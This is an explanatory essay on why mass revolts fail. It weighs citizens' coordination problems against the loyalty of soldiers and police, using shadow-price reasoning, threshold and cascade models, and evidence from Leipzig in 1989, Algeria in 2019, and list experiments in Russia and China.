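# Why revolts fail: citizens who cannot coordinate or soldiers who stay loyal

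## Revolts, enforcers and the two explanations of failure

A revolt is a mass attempt, mostly by civilians, to remove a ruler or a regime outside the regime's own rules. Many unpopular governments never face a revolt, and many that do survive it. Political scientists and economists offer two main explanations. The first is that citizens cannot coordinate. They hide what they think and each waits for the others to move, so the crowd that could bring the ruler down never gathers. The second is that the crowd may well gather but loses because soldiers and police obey the ruler.

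Revolt is only one way a ruler can lose office. Colleagues can push him out, officers can seize power, or he can die or miscalculate and lose an election. In *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif repeat an estimate that a quarter of the autocrats who left office between 2010 and 2012 did so amid a mass revolt. Those years included the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings across the Middle East and North Africa, so the share is presumably lower in quieter periods.

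### Why the many obey the few

Writers were asking why the many obey the few long before social science existed. Étienne de la Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student around 1550, asked how whole nations could suffer under one man who has "no other power than the power they give him". He answered that people submit largely out of habit and for small favours, and that the tyrant would fall if they stopped serving him. Earlier in the *Discourse*, he argues that the subjects themselves supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them.

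This advice is hard to fault if a nation can act as one body. But if a single farmer stops serving on his own, the tyrant's men arrest him and everyone else goes on serving as before.

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so a government rests only on "opinion", by which he chiefly meant people's belief that it serves their interests or has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, against their will, but he had to lead his mamluks or praetorian guards, the soldiers closest to the throne, by their opinion. On this view, a despot could do without the goodwill of his subjects as long as he kept that of these soldiers.

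La Boétie thought guards mattered less. He considered them mostly ceremonial, and remarked that Roman emperors were more often killed by their own archers than saved by them. In his view, a tyrant was kept in power by a chain of people with something to gain: five or six who have the ruler's ear, six hundred who profit under them, six thousand under those, and so on down to millions. In the end, he wrote, almost as many people find tyranny to their advantage as would prefer liberty. If that is true of a given country, the absence of revolt there needs no further explanation. The two modern accounts deal with a different case, in which most people would like to be rid of the ruler, and try to explain what stops them.

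### The steps of a revolt

A revolt can fail at any of six successive steps: discontent, organisation, turnout, an order to repress, obedience or refusal, and the outcome.

A revolt requires enough people to want the ruler gone, but discontent alone predicts little about whether they will revolt. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." He also cites work by the social scientists Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and the level of collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Kuran points out that hungry people will revolt only if they blame the government for their hunger and believe that revolting would help. People who see nobody else in the street have good reason to doubt that it would help.

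Organisation means somebody supplies a time, a place and a demand. A disciplined party may do this, but much looser arrangements have been enough. Kuran describes the leadership of the French Revolution as a hastily formed coalition of informal associations with a rather ill-defined goal. Lohmann (1994) counted forty-two mass demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. All were on Mondays, so anyone thinking of joining would have known when to come.

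Turnout is the number or share of citizens who openly take part in a revolt. Someone who curses the president only at home adds to discontent but not to turnout. At this step, the revolt also becomes visible to the ruler, foreign governments, and other discontented citizens.

The ruler may respond with concessions, as the Shah of Iran did in 1978 when he abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed several of his former ministers. Kuran doubts that any concession could have saved him by then, because crowds can grow faster than a regime can change, and few would have believed the Shah if he had suddenly promised to rule as the clergy wished. More often, rulers use force. According to Rasler and colleagues, autocrats use the police and security forces against popular protests, and sometimes the military as well.

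Such an order goes to the enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police and security agents who carry out a ruler's repression. They can obey or refuse, and refusal includes any failure to carry out the order, from officers finding reasons to arrive late to whole divisions changing sides. Rasler and colleagues note that an army that does not obey may stand by as a neutral spectator, remove the ruler and keep control of the state for itself, or split into opposing factions. Kelley, writing about the 2000 uprising in Serbia that ended Slobodan Milošević's rule, treats the order to repress, the deployment of forces and the military's shirking as separate stages. The distinction is useful because soldiers can leave their barracks as instructed and still not do what the ruler sent them to do.

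Protesters anticipate this step and try to influence it. According to Rasler and colleagues, Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003 got its name from a last-minute decision to have demonstrators carry long-stemmed roses so that the units defending the parliament building could see they were unarmed.

A large and frightening revolt can still end with the old ruler in place. Beck, in *Revolutions Against the State*, borrows from Charles Tilly the idea of a "revolutionary situation", in which two or more blocs make effective and incompatible claims to control the state. Beck notes that every social revolution passes through such a situation, but many such situations never become revolutions. A revolt succeeds if the ruler or regime goes, whether or not democracy follows. Rasler and colleagues find that the deeper the military's involvement in the change, the less democratic the new regime tends to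 be. A coup is a separate matter. Kuran excludes from his definition of revolution a change in which one set of leaders replaces another without popular participation or much effect on the social order.

Real events are less orderly than this sequence. Police may arrest an organiser months before a crowd forms, so enforcers can act near the start of the sequence as well as near its end. Protesters also decide whether to turn out partly by guessing what the soldiers will do. The sequence is still accurate enough to show where the two explanations differ.

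### Where each explanation puts the break

According to the coordination view, revolts usually fail before people take to the streets. Discontent exists, and may be widespread, but people keep it private. Kuran attributes this to preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political preference that differs from one's private one because of social or state pressure. When most people do this, a government that nearly everyone dislikes can look unshakeable, even to its opponents. This leads to coordination failure, in which people who would act together stay home because each expects the others to stay home.

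This view is appealing largely because observers have been so bad at predicting revolutions. In September 1977 the CIA concluded that Iran was an island of stability and that the Shah's position was very secure. He fled sixteen months later. Even his chief opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, was telling close associates as late as the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. Kuran argues that the evidence needed to predict a revolution lay in the private opinions of people who had every reason to keep quiet. Lohmann makes a related argument about Leipzig. She argues that the Monday demonstrations made public some of the hidden information about how malign the East German regime was, and that the regime was no longer viable once that information was out. Lohmann emphasizes what people learned about the government, while Kuran emphasizes what they learned about each other,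 but both place the decisive change among ordinary citizens.

Surprise alone does not prove them right, though, because conscripts can hide their sympathies as well as shopkeepers can. An army full of conscripts who did so would also look loyal until it was ordered to shoot.

On the enforcer view, the decisive factor is whether soldiers obey orders. Katharine Chorley made this argument in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943). According to The Spectator's review, *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), her main thesis was that the political position of the armed forces, and their resulting actions, generally decide whether a revolutionary movement succeeds. The reviewer called the book pioneer work and noted that she had apparently relied on other historians' accounts throughout. In *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force*, Russell (1974) tested the idea more systematically by comparing how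 the armed forces behaved in seven successful and seven unsuccessful rebellions. Her cases include a failed Cuban rebellion in 1912 and a successful one in 1959. Skocpol, in *France, Russia, China* and her 1979 book *States and Social Revolutions*, argued that the great social revolutions became possible when the old regimes' administrations and armies broke apart.

More recent writers make a weaker version of this claim. *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (Barany, 2013) argues that revolutions can seldom succeed without the support of the regime's coercive apparatus, above all the regular army. Barany treats the army's support, or at least its neutrality, as necessary for success, but adds that the army's response is not the only thing that predicts the outcome. His position is more cautious than that of the sociologist Stanislaw Andrzejewski, whom he quotes as saying that no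 revolt can succeed while the government keeps the loyalty of its armed forces. Rasler and colleagues studied thirty-six nonviolent civilian revolts since 1945 that changed the regime, and reach a conclusion close to Barany's, that protest can bring down a government, but in most cases only if the military permits it.

All of this evidence is imperfect. The thirty-six cases are all successes, so they cannot show how often a revolt failed even though the military stepped aside. Russell's set includes failures, but it also includes the Chinese Communists' victory of 1949, which ended a long civil war and has little in common with a crowd of civilians facing police.

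The enforcers' strength matters as well as their loyalty. In nineteenth-century South America, according to *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*, armies were so small, untrained and poorly equipped that they could neither deter revolts nor easily put them down. Governments later built stronger and more professional forces, largely with money from the export boom of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Soldiers' loyalty can therefore explain why a revolt fails only if the soldiers are also strong enough to defeat it.

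The two camps disagree more about what enforcers are than about the facts of any one uprising. Kuran's model has no separate army. A government's hold on power depends on public support, with each person's support weighted by his influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. An officer who changes sides is one more person joining the opposition, though an unusually useful one. Chorley and Russell treat the armed forces as a separate body whose conduct needs its own explanation. Kuran does report a detail about Russia that fits their view well. Early in 1917, people widely believed that the Tsar had the army's allegiance and that a revolution was out of the question without the army's cooperation. They were wrong about the army's allegiance, but while the belief lasted it gave citizens a reason to stay at home.

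### Loyalty and refusal

When a writer who attributes failed revolts to the enforcers' loyalty calls the army "the problem", it can be unclear whether the problem is the citizens' or the ruler's. The enforcers' loyalty is an obstacle for citizens who want the ruler gone, while their possible refusal to follow orders is a danger to the ruler. Anything that makes refusal more likely therefore lowers the citizens' obstacle and raises the ruler's danger.

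Rulers also think about whether their soldiers will stay loyal. After the Second World War, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia built up an Imperial Guard as a crack force loyal to him personally. In December 1960, while he was abroad, the Guard, not the regular army, attempted a coup and briefly took the capital, as Barany recounts. No mass uprising supported the coup, but it still showed the emperor that the guards he had chosen were the people best placed to remove him.

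If revolts usually fail because citizens cannot coordinate, automated surveillance deserves the most attention, because it could make organising and turning out even harder. If the outcome usually depends on whether soldiers and police obey, the larger change would come from machines that do their work. Hume thought that even a despot must keep the good opinion of his guards, but a ruler with enough of these machines might no longer need to.

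## What it means for one constraint to be the binding one

A revolt succeeds only if a crowd gathers and soldiers and police fail to crush it. Both explanations of failure can therefore be true of the same country in the same year. Deciding which obstacle matters more requires a rule for comparing them, and economists have borrowed one from the mathematics of optimisation.

### Shadow prices

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the best result possible within certain limits, called constraints, such as the largest profit a factory can make with the machine hours it has. The shadow price of a constraint is how much the best result changes when the limit loosens by one unit. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best result from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2. The unit is meant to be small compared with the limit, as in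 going from 5,000 to 5,001, which makes the shadow price a rate of change, like a derivative.

Some constraints have a shadow price of zero, meaning that relaxing them slightly would not improve the result. The University of Trieste's *Duality and sensitivity analysis* (2021) gives an example with three resources. The best plan uses only two of the four available units of the first resource, so a fifth unit would add nothing. The plan uses up the other two resources, and more of either would improve the result, so these two constraints bind. Increasing the second resource from its initial 12 units helps only up to 18, after which another constraint prevents further improvement.

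Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied this idea to countries that had carried out long lists of economic reforms and still grew slowly. A government can rarely fix everything, so they wanted to know which fix would help most. They write the effect on welfare, u, of a small change in one distortion, τⱼ, as

du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μˢᵢ − μᵖᵢ)/∂τⱼ

A distortion is anything, such as a tax or a market failure, that makes an activity's value to society (μˢ) differ from its value to the people doing it (μᵖ). The multiplier λⱼ, or shadow price, is the gain from slightly reducing distortion j on its own. The sum collects the side effects on every other distorted activity. These can make a sensible reform harmful, but they are very hard to predict. Hausmann and his co-authors therefore recommend targeting the distortions with the largest direct effects, which they call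 the most binding constraints.

A large and obvious shortage may have a small shadow price. In the 1990s, El Salvador grew slowly, saved and invested little, and had a poorly schooled workforce. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that firms lacked profitable things to invest in, and that extra saving or schooling would have done little for growth at the time. Banks had more money than local firms wanted to borrow, and their lending rates were the lowest among sixteen Latin American countries. Money from emigrants poured in without any visible effect on investment, and educated workers earned a smaller premium than in most of the region. In Brazil, a shortage of savings did hold growth back. The country also saved little, but it had borrowed abroad to the limit, and its real overnight interest rate in 1998 was over 30 per cent.

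The binding constraint on a revolt is the obstacle whose easing would most raise the chance of success if the other obstacles stayed the same. This definition follows growth economists, who look for the constraint with the largest shadow price. In the textbook sense, by contrast, several constraints can bind at once.

### An invented country

Suppose that in some country the chance of a mass turnout in a given year is 0.05, and the chance that the enforcers refuse orders if the crowd turns out is 0.4. Suppose also that a revolt succeeds if and only if both happen. The chance of success that year is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or one in fifty.

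| Change | Chance of turnout | Chance of refusal, given turnout | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Add 0.1 to turnout | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Add 0.1 to refusal | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| Double turnout | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Double refusal | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

When the chance of turnout is 0.05 and the chance of refusal is 0.4, adding 0.1 to the chance of turnout triples the chance of success, while adding 0.1 to the chance of refusal raises it by only a quarter. Sympathetic soldiers help only in the rare years when a crowd turns out. The chance of success is the product of these two chances, so the shadow price of each equals the other, 0.4 for turnout and 0.05 for refusal. Turnout is the binding constraint because its shadow price is eight times as high.

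Yet doubling either factor doubles the chance of success, and on that comparison neither binds more than the other. Doubling turnout means adding 5 percentage points, while doubling refusal means adding 40. Which comparison is right depends on what people can change and how much effort it takes. Suppose the opposition could spend a year raising the chance of turnout from 0.05 to 0.06, or spend it talking to soldiers and raise the chance of refusal from 0.4 to 0.6. The first plan gives a success rate of 0.024 and the second 0.03. In this country, the soldiers are the better target whenever the same effort adds more than eight times as many points to refusal as to turnout. So a claim that turnout is the binding constraint is incomplete until somebody states the size of the changes being compared and preferably the effort each would take, though nobody has figures for that effort.

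The binding constraint can also change over time. If the chance of turnout in the invented country rose to 0.5, the shadow price of refusal would also rise to 0.5, overtaking the 0.4 for turnout. Hausmann and colleagues describe a similar change in the Dominican Republic, where modest reforms in the early 1990s set off a decade of fast growth. The country's institutions had always been weak, but they held it back more as the economy grew. Its banks grew beyond what officials could supervise, and a banking crisis ended the boom.

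This product simplifies real revolts. A ruler may flee before anyone orders the troops to fire, and a mutiny may lead to a civil war that the ruler wins. The calculation also holds one factor fixed while the other changes, although the size of a crowd can affect what soldiers do.

### Necessary conditions and frequent causes

In the invented country, a revolt needs both turnout and refusal to succeed, but only turnout binds, at least when comparing equal additions to each. Barany's claim that revolutions seldom succeed without the army's support or neutrality could therefore be correct in a country where the army is not the binding constraint. The Growth Lab at Harvard describes its method as finding which of the many things needed for sustained growth is holding back progress the most. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, add that a shortage of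 skills binds only when skills are scarcer than the other things firms need to go with them, so nobody can tell whether skills bind by studying skills alone. Similarly, even with a perfect measure of an army's loyalty, we could not tell whether loyalty was the binding constraint without some estimate of how likely a crowd was.

Counting failures does not show which constraint is binding either. In a typical hundred years, the invented country would have ninety-five years without a mass turnout, three in which troops crushed the crowd, and two in which a revolt succeeded. A historian who studied only the five years with crowds would find that obedient soldiers caused every failure, even though turnout is the binding constraint.

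Including the quiet years helps, but it can make turnout look like the binding constraint when refusal is. Suppose the chance that a crowd turns out is 0.5 and the chance that the troops then refuse orders is 0.2. In a hundred years there would be fifty without a crowd, forty in which the troops defeated the crowd, and ten successes. The lack of a crowd is the most frequent cause of failure. But adding 0.1 to the chance of turnout raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.12, while adding 0.1 to the chance of refusal raises it to 0.15, so refusal is the binding constraint.

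### Testing for a binding constraint

Nobody observes these probabilities directly, so the growth economists look for indirect signs. Santos and Hani credit four tests to Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, whose *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008) was meant to make the method usable. If something is a binding constraint, its price should be high, growth or investment should pick up when its supply improves, and people should be trying to get around the shortage. Businesses that need little of it should also be doing better than businesses that need a lot. This last test is nicknamed "camels and hippos", after an animal you would expect to find in a desert and one you would not.

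The price test works poorly for revolts because turnout and soldiers' refusal have no market price. A ruler's spending on his guards is some guide, but it mainly shows where he thinks the danger lies. A more promising test is whether revolts begin to succeed when one constraint loosens. Ideally, an event would make it easier for citizens to gather without affecting the army, or change the soldiers' attitude without affecting the citizens, but real events tend to affect both groups at once.

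The ways organisers try to get around obstacles are evidence of which constraint they believe is binding, though they can be wrong. Organisers who call a protest for a day when people gather anyway are dealing with the coordination problem, while the Georgian demonstrators who carried roses were dealing with the soldiers. Another test is to look at the revolts that do occur. If coordination binds, they should come disproportionately from people who need little help coordinating, such as congregations or factory workforces. If soldiers' obedience binds, revolts should be more common where enforcers are few or have close ties to the crowd. A country could easily show both patterns, in which case this test would not separate the two explanations.

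### Easing a constraint and tightening it

All the changes in the table help the revolt, but a ruler wants to lower the numbers. In the first version of the invented country, cutting the chance of refusal by 0.1 lowers the chance of success only from 0.02 to 0.015, so small cuts in refusal matter as little as small gains. Cutting the chance of refusal to zero, however, ends all chance of success, as would cutting turnout to zero.

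Citizens need both turnout and refusal to be reasonably likely, while the ruler only has to eliminate one. If the troops were certain to refuse orders, the chance of success would still be only 0.05, because most years would have no crowd. If turnout were certain, the chance would be 0.4, because the troops would still obey more often than not. The ruler can survive a mass turnout if his guards will fire on any crowd and can defeat it. If he can stop every crowd from forming, their loyalty may never be tested.

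A constraint that hardly binds today can determine the outcome if someone tightens it far enough. In the Trieste example, the best plan uses only two of the four available units of the first resource, so the limit could fall to two without any loss, but any further cut would make the result worse. Nobody could have predicted this from the limit's shadow price at four units, which was zero. Similarly, evidence that refusal matters little to the success of revolts now would be a poor reason to ignore a change that made refusal impossible.

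### Algeria in 2019

A ruler's fall can also be wrongly credited to whatever happened last. In February 2019, Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, announced that he would seek a fifth consecutive term, and massive street protests followed. In Gleditsch, Olar and Radean's account, *Going, going, gone?*, he dropped out of the race on 11 March and said on 1 April that he would step down before May. The protests continued. The military called for him to be declared unfit to rule, under an article of the constitution that covers a president too ill to do the job, and on 2 April he announced that he would give up power immediately.

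Going by the order of events, the army removed the leader. But Gleditsch and colleagues point out that one could equally call the protests the ultimate cause, because the military probably would not have acted without them. They compare this to death certificates, on which doctors often disagree about the underlying cause. Official accounts are not much help. When East Germany's Politburo voted to dismiss Erich Honecker during mass protests in 1989, he voted for his own dismissal and officially resigned because of poor health.

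Because the two factors multiply, the argument about which one brought down Bouteflika in Algeria has no natural end. If he fell because a crowd came out and the army then turned on him, the whole result depended on each of them, and there is no sensible way to split the credit.

Identifying the binding constraint means asking whether, in January 2019, before the marches, a slightly higher chance of mass protest would have endangered Bouteflika more than a slightly higher chance that the army would abandon him if protests came. The army did abandon him within two months of his announcement, which is some reason to think that its loyalty was never very firm and that mass protest had been the harder condition to meet. This is weak evidence, because one success cannot show how likely either event was beforehand, and the officers may have changed their minds only when they saw how many people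 were in the street. Gleditsch and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a more general question, whether mass dissent makes leaders more likely to leave office by any route.

### When nobody protests

In Algeria, both the citizens and the army at least did something that outsiders could observe. Now suppose that people in another invented country believe, correctly, that the troops have only a 0.05 chance of refusing to shoot. The chance of a mass turnout is therefore only 0.01. Year after year, nobody marches and the troops never have to fire. According to earlier research cited by Gleditsch and colleagues, rulers can use surveillance and pre-emptive repression to deter mobilisation altogether, so a long quiet period may result from force that hardly anyone sees.

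With the other factor held constant, turnout appears to be the binding constraint here, with a shadow price of 0.05 against 0.01 for refusal. But suppose the soldiers change their minds, raising the chance of refusal to 0.4, and citizens hear about it and become less afraid, raising the chance of turnout to 0.2. The chance of success then rises 160-fold, from 0.0005 to 0.08. If turnout had stayed at 0.01, the chance of success would have reached only 0.004. Most of the gain comes from the soldiers' effect on the citizens. The growth economists' equation includes this kind of side effect in its second term, but a calculation that holds everything else constant leaves it out.

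If citizens wrongly believed the troops were loyal, as Russians did of the Tsar's army early in 1917, the streets would be just as empty as if the troops really were loyal. But reliable news from the barracks might then be enough to bring people out, without any change in the soldiers. To an outsider, both cases could look the same as a country where people have little fear of the army but cannot agree on a day to march.

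## Hidden preferences, thresholds and cascades

The coordination explanation depends on people hiding their private preferences, which Kuran defines as the positions they would take in a secret ballot. When the Shah of Iran founded the Rastakhiz (Resurgence) Party four years before his fall, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join, though by later accounts many resented having to.

Those accounts need some caution because, as Kuran points out, people have reason after a revolution to claim that they lost faith in the old regime early. But several clerics who became prominent under Khomeini had also restrained their criticism until the eve of the revolution, and some had even served in organisations linked to the Shah's government.

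### What it costs to hide a view

Kuran assumes that no ordinary citizen can change the government alone. A person therefore takes the government as given and considers only how each public position would help or harm him.

Part of the answer is reputation. People reward and punish each other for their politics, and a larger camp can offer more company and support. The rest is integrity. Pretending to hold a view is unpleasant, and more so the further it is from one's real view. Kuran writes the two payoffs as

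support the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

support the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here x is how strongly the person privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of the country he expects to side with it. f and F give the reputational benefits of backing the government and the opposition, respectively, and each rises as that camp grows. N is the satisfaction he gets from taking a public position close to his private one. He joins the opposition when the total for the opposition is larger than the total for the government.

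As S rises, opposing the government becomes more attractive and supporting it less so. A person's threshold is the value of S at which he switches to the opposition. Kuran gives everyone the same f, F and N, so thresholds differ only because private preferences do, and the people who most dislike the government have the lowest thresholds. This explains why the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once. Those who sincerely preferred him found it hardest to pretend otherwise, and some kept supporting him even after he had gone.

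### Ten people and one change of mind

In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, Kuran shows what thresholds can do in a society of ten people. Their thresholds, in per cent, are

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so opposition stands at 10 per cent. The next two will join only if opposition reaches 20 per cent, so they keep quiet, and so does everyone after them.

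Now suppose the second person has a bad encounter with an official and his threshold falls from 20 to 10. He joins the first person, bringing the total in opposition to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third to join, which raises the total to 30 per cent and draws in the fourth. This continues until nine of the ten are in open opposition. Only the last person, with a threshold of 100, holds out.

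Opposition has risen from 10 to 90 per cent, although the average threshold has fallen only from 47 to 46. Small changes could also have prevented this. If the third person's threshold had been 30, the same bad encounter would have produced only one extra dissident. If the police had arrested the first person beforehand, nobody would have protested.

The threshold idea is older than Kuran's work. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join first. Instigators have a threshold of zero. Respectable citizens, who lose more if arrested, may need to see 80 or 90 per cent of the group rioting. In such a model, a hundred people who would each follow a single rioter do nothing if nobody will go first, while a much less eager hundred, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, all riot. Kuran added hidden preferences,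 which explain why the people in such a sequence cannot see it themselves.

In his 1989 article, Kuran also proposed a measure of how explosive a quiet country is. Its "revolutionary potential" is the share of support the opposition would gain in a revolution minus the jump in its expected support needed to start one. Two countries would look the same to a visitor if nobody outside the opposition's leadership openly opposed the government in either, yet their potentials could differ. In one, people would have to believe that more than 50 per cent had joined the opposition before the movement would grow on its own, and it would then settle at 80 per cent, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the other, the movement would start growing at 20 per cent and eventually include everyone, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

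In this version of the model, growing hatred of the government cannot start a revolution by itself. Kuran gives an example in which a fifth of the population is as hostile to the government as the scale allows, yet nobody revolts, because going first isn't worthwhile even for these people. In the ten-person society, one dissident is always in the open, so a private change of opinion can be enough to start a revolution. The outcomes differ because only the ten-person society has someone with a threshold of zero.

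### Three processes called cascades

Writers on revolution use the word "cascade" for at least three processes. In Kuran's bandwagon, each person who joins makes joining safer or more rewarding for the next. People needn't learn anything new about the government, because they already know what they think of it and start to say so once enough others have. Near the end, people who liked the old regime also join, because they now find it wise to pretend they didn't.

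The strict information cascade works in almost the opposite way, because people disregard what they privately know. Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models of it in 1992. Suppose people decide one at a time whether to sign a petition accusing a minister of theft. Signing is free and safe, and everyone wants only to be right. Before anyone has a clue, guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each person then gets one private clue, which is correct two times in three, and can see what earlier people did but not their clues. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows his own clue.

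If the first two people sign, the third can infer that both had clues pointing to guilt. He signs even if his own clue points to innocence, because theirs outweigh it two to one. The fourth person and everyone after him are in the same position, so a petition with a thousand names rests on two clues. Even if the minister is honest, there is a one in nine chance that both clues were wrong and everybody signs. Because so little evidence supports the petition, one reliable piece of public news could also change the whole crowd's mind.

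It is unclear how often real people behave like this. The working paper *Informational Cascades* reports that laboratory experiments have given contradictory results, though Anderson and Holt (1997) confirmed the model.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, applied to Leipzig a model in which citizens learn about the regime from protest turnout. Each citizen knows only a little about how bad the regime is. Because marching is risky, citizens can infer something about what the marchers know from how many people march. The effect depends on how turnout compares with what people expected, so even a huge march can be a disappointment. Moderate citizens also change more minds by marching than committed dissidents do, because everyone expects the dissidents to march, while moderates would hardly take the risk without a good reason. The model differs from a strict information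 cascade, in which private knowledge stays hidden, because citizens here act on what they know and reveal it through turnout.

A ruler would need a different response to each. Harsher punishment might stop a bandwagon, and convincing evidence of the minister's honesty would stop the petition. In Lohmann's model, the ruler would want turnout to be lower than people expect, or at least to hide the real number from them.

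### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

Lohmann divided Leipzig's Monday demonstrations into five cycles. East Germany's largest single demonstration was in East Berlin on 4 November 1989, but over that autumn Leipzig had a higher total turnout, and a larger share of its population took part.

People had met at St Nicholas Church on Mondays to pray for peace since the early 1980s. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 gathered there with banners calling for "an open country with free people", according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling communist party). Three weeks later, about 5,000 marched on the city's ring road for the first time. Police had blocked the way to the market, so the crowd took another route and joined people waiting in the side streets. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* attributes the police's failure to intervene to surprise. The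 following Monday, up to 20,000 marched and the security forces tried to block them, according to the same museum's *October 2, 1989*.

On 9 October, local officials and police expected and prepared for violence. Wolfgang Schneider's account in *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes 70,000 "fearful yet unyielding" demonstrators facing massive security forces. The crowd stayed peaceful, local leaders chose restraint, and the forces did not fire. Schneider considers it unclear whether there was a special order to shoot that day, but he thinks the question is not decisive because Honecker's secret order of 26 September, which covered expected "riots", was still in force.

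A week later, 120,000 people gathered, according to European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989*. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that police again stayed on the sidelines and that the official news agency and the main evening television news broke with tradition by covering the march. In Lohmann's terms, people across the country could now learn the turnout. Honecker resigned before the 23 October march, which drew an estimated 250,000 people according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*.

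These counts are rough. The *Los Angeles Times* put the 9 October crowd at 50,000, not 70,000, and its article *E. Germans Hold Big Protests* reported only "more than 100,000" for 23 October. But turnout grew every week by any of these counts.

The growth up to 9 October is good evidence for some kind of cascade. Even on the lower count, the crowd more than doubled that week, although people had good reason to fear violence. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* points out that the authorities in communist countries had always suppressed comparable protests by force. In East Germany itself, Soviet tanks had put down the rising of 1953. The official death toll was twenty-five, but Lohmann cites archive material suggesting that hundreds may have died.

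The later growth is much harder to interpret. After 9 October, people knew that 70,000 others had marched and that the security forces had let them, and either fact could have brought out the next 50,000. The earlier weeks are also somewhat hard to interpret, since the crowd of 2 October followed a march that police had not stopped. Lohmann acknowledges in a note that in a more complex model, people would learn how repressive the regime was from how the police treated demonstrators.

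Fear of the enforcers may have been falling before anyone marched. Lohmann cites research suggesting that Gorbachev's changes in the Soviet Union made protesting in East Germany less risky. Tens of thousands of people had also left for the West over the summer, which encouraged those who stayed to speak up. In the ten-person example, several thresholds would have dropped at once. Many people may then have marched for the same reason, and only part of the protests' growth would have come from people following the example of others.

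Leipzig therefore shows that a crowd can grow from about 1,200 to tens of thousands in five weeks under a repressive government, but not that such a crowd would have won against troops who fired. It also isn't a clear case of troops refusing to shoot, because if nobody gave the order that evening, the soldiers and police had nothing to refuse and the local leaders made the decisive choice.

Lohmann's explanation fits what happened afterwards. The demonstrations went on into 1991 but slowly died away, as one would expect if their main effect had been to reveal something that everyone now knew. However, people also had less to march against once the old regime had gone.

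### Measuring hidden opposition

Researchers can try to measure preference falsification before a revolution with a list experiment. They randomly assign respondents to see either three harmless items or the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many items they agree with, so usually nobody can tell whether a particular person agrees with the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with it.

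Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used this method in Russia in early 2015, with about 1,600 respondents in each wave. In January, people shown a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent who said they did when asked directly. The gap was not statistically significant, so there was little sign that Russians were hiding their opposition.

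The team repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 and found much larger gaps. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report that the lists of 2020 and 2021 put Putin's support 9 to 23 percentage points below the direct answers. Some lists put it at only 40 per cent.

This may not be evidence of fear, because support also fell on the researchers' placebo lists, which asked about figures whom Russians had no obvious reason to be afraid of judging honestly, such as Fidel Castro. In 2021, Castro's support fell from 56 per cent in direct answers to 34 per cent on the list, and that of Leonid Brezhnev, the former Soviet leader, fell from 61 to 39. Few people can have felt obliged to pretend to like Castro, so it is more likely that respondents undercount when a list gets longer, which the researchers call artificial deflation. They conclude that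 Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested.

The gaps in China look larger still. Researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 in November, matching the sample to the census by age, gender, income and province. About 94 per cent supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, compared with an estimated 65 to 70 per cent when lists were used. Agreement that China's system of government is best was more than 85 per cent with direct questions and just over 50 per cent with lists. The researchers regard even these lower figures as upper limits, because people answering online may still have worried about surveillance.

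Other Chinese evidence points to less falsification. *Making the List* describes a list experiment that Tang (2016) included in a nationally representative face-to-face survey in 2012–13, which found only 4 percentage points more distrust than direct questions had shown. The Russian placebo results are another reason for doubt. In June 2022, when Frye and colleagues replaced the politicians on their lists with everyday statements, the lists underestimated Castro's support by 31 points. The Chinese lists also used statements, and an error of that size could explain the whole gap in support for Xi. But Frye and colleagues also mention a Russian list experiment with online respondents that produced errors in the opposite direction, so the direction of error in an online list in China is hard to predict.

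The Chinese result on fear is harder to dismiss. When asked directly, 64 per cent of respondents in June said they would not protest, and only 8 per cent of those gave fear as the reason. On the lists, nearly 40 per cent of respondents agreed that fear of the consequences kept them from protesting. Undercounting would make this number too low, but careless answers might have inflated it, since random errors can push estimates towards 50 per cent.

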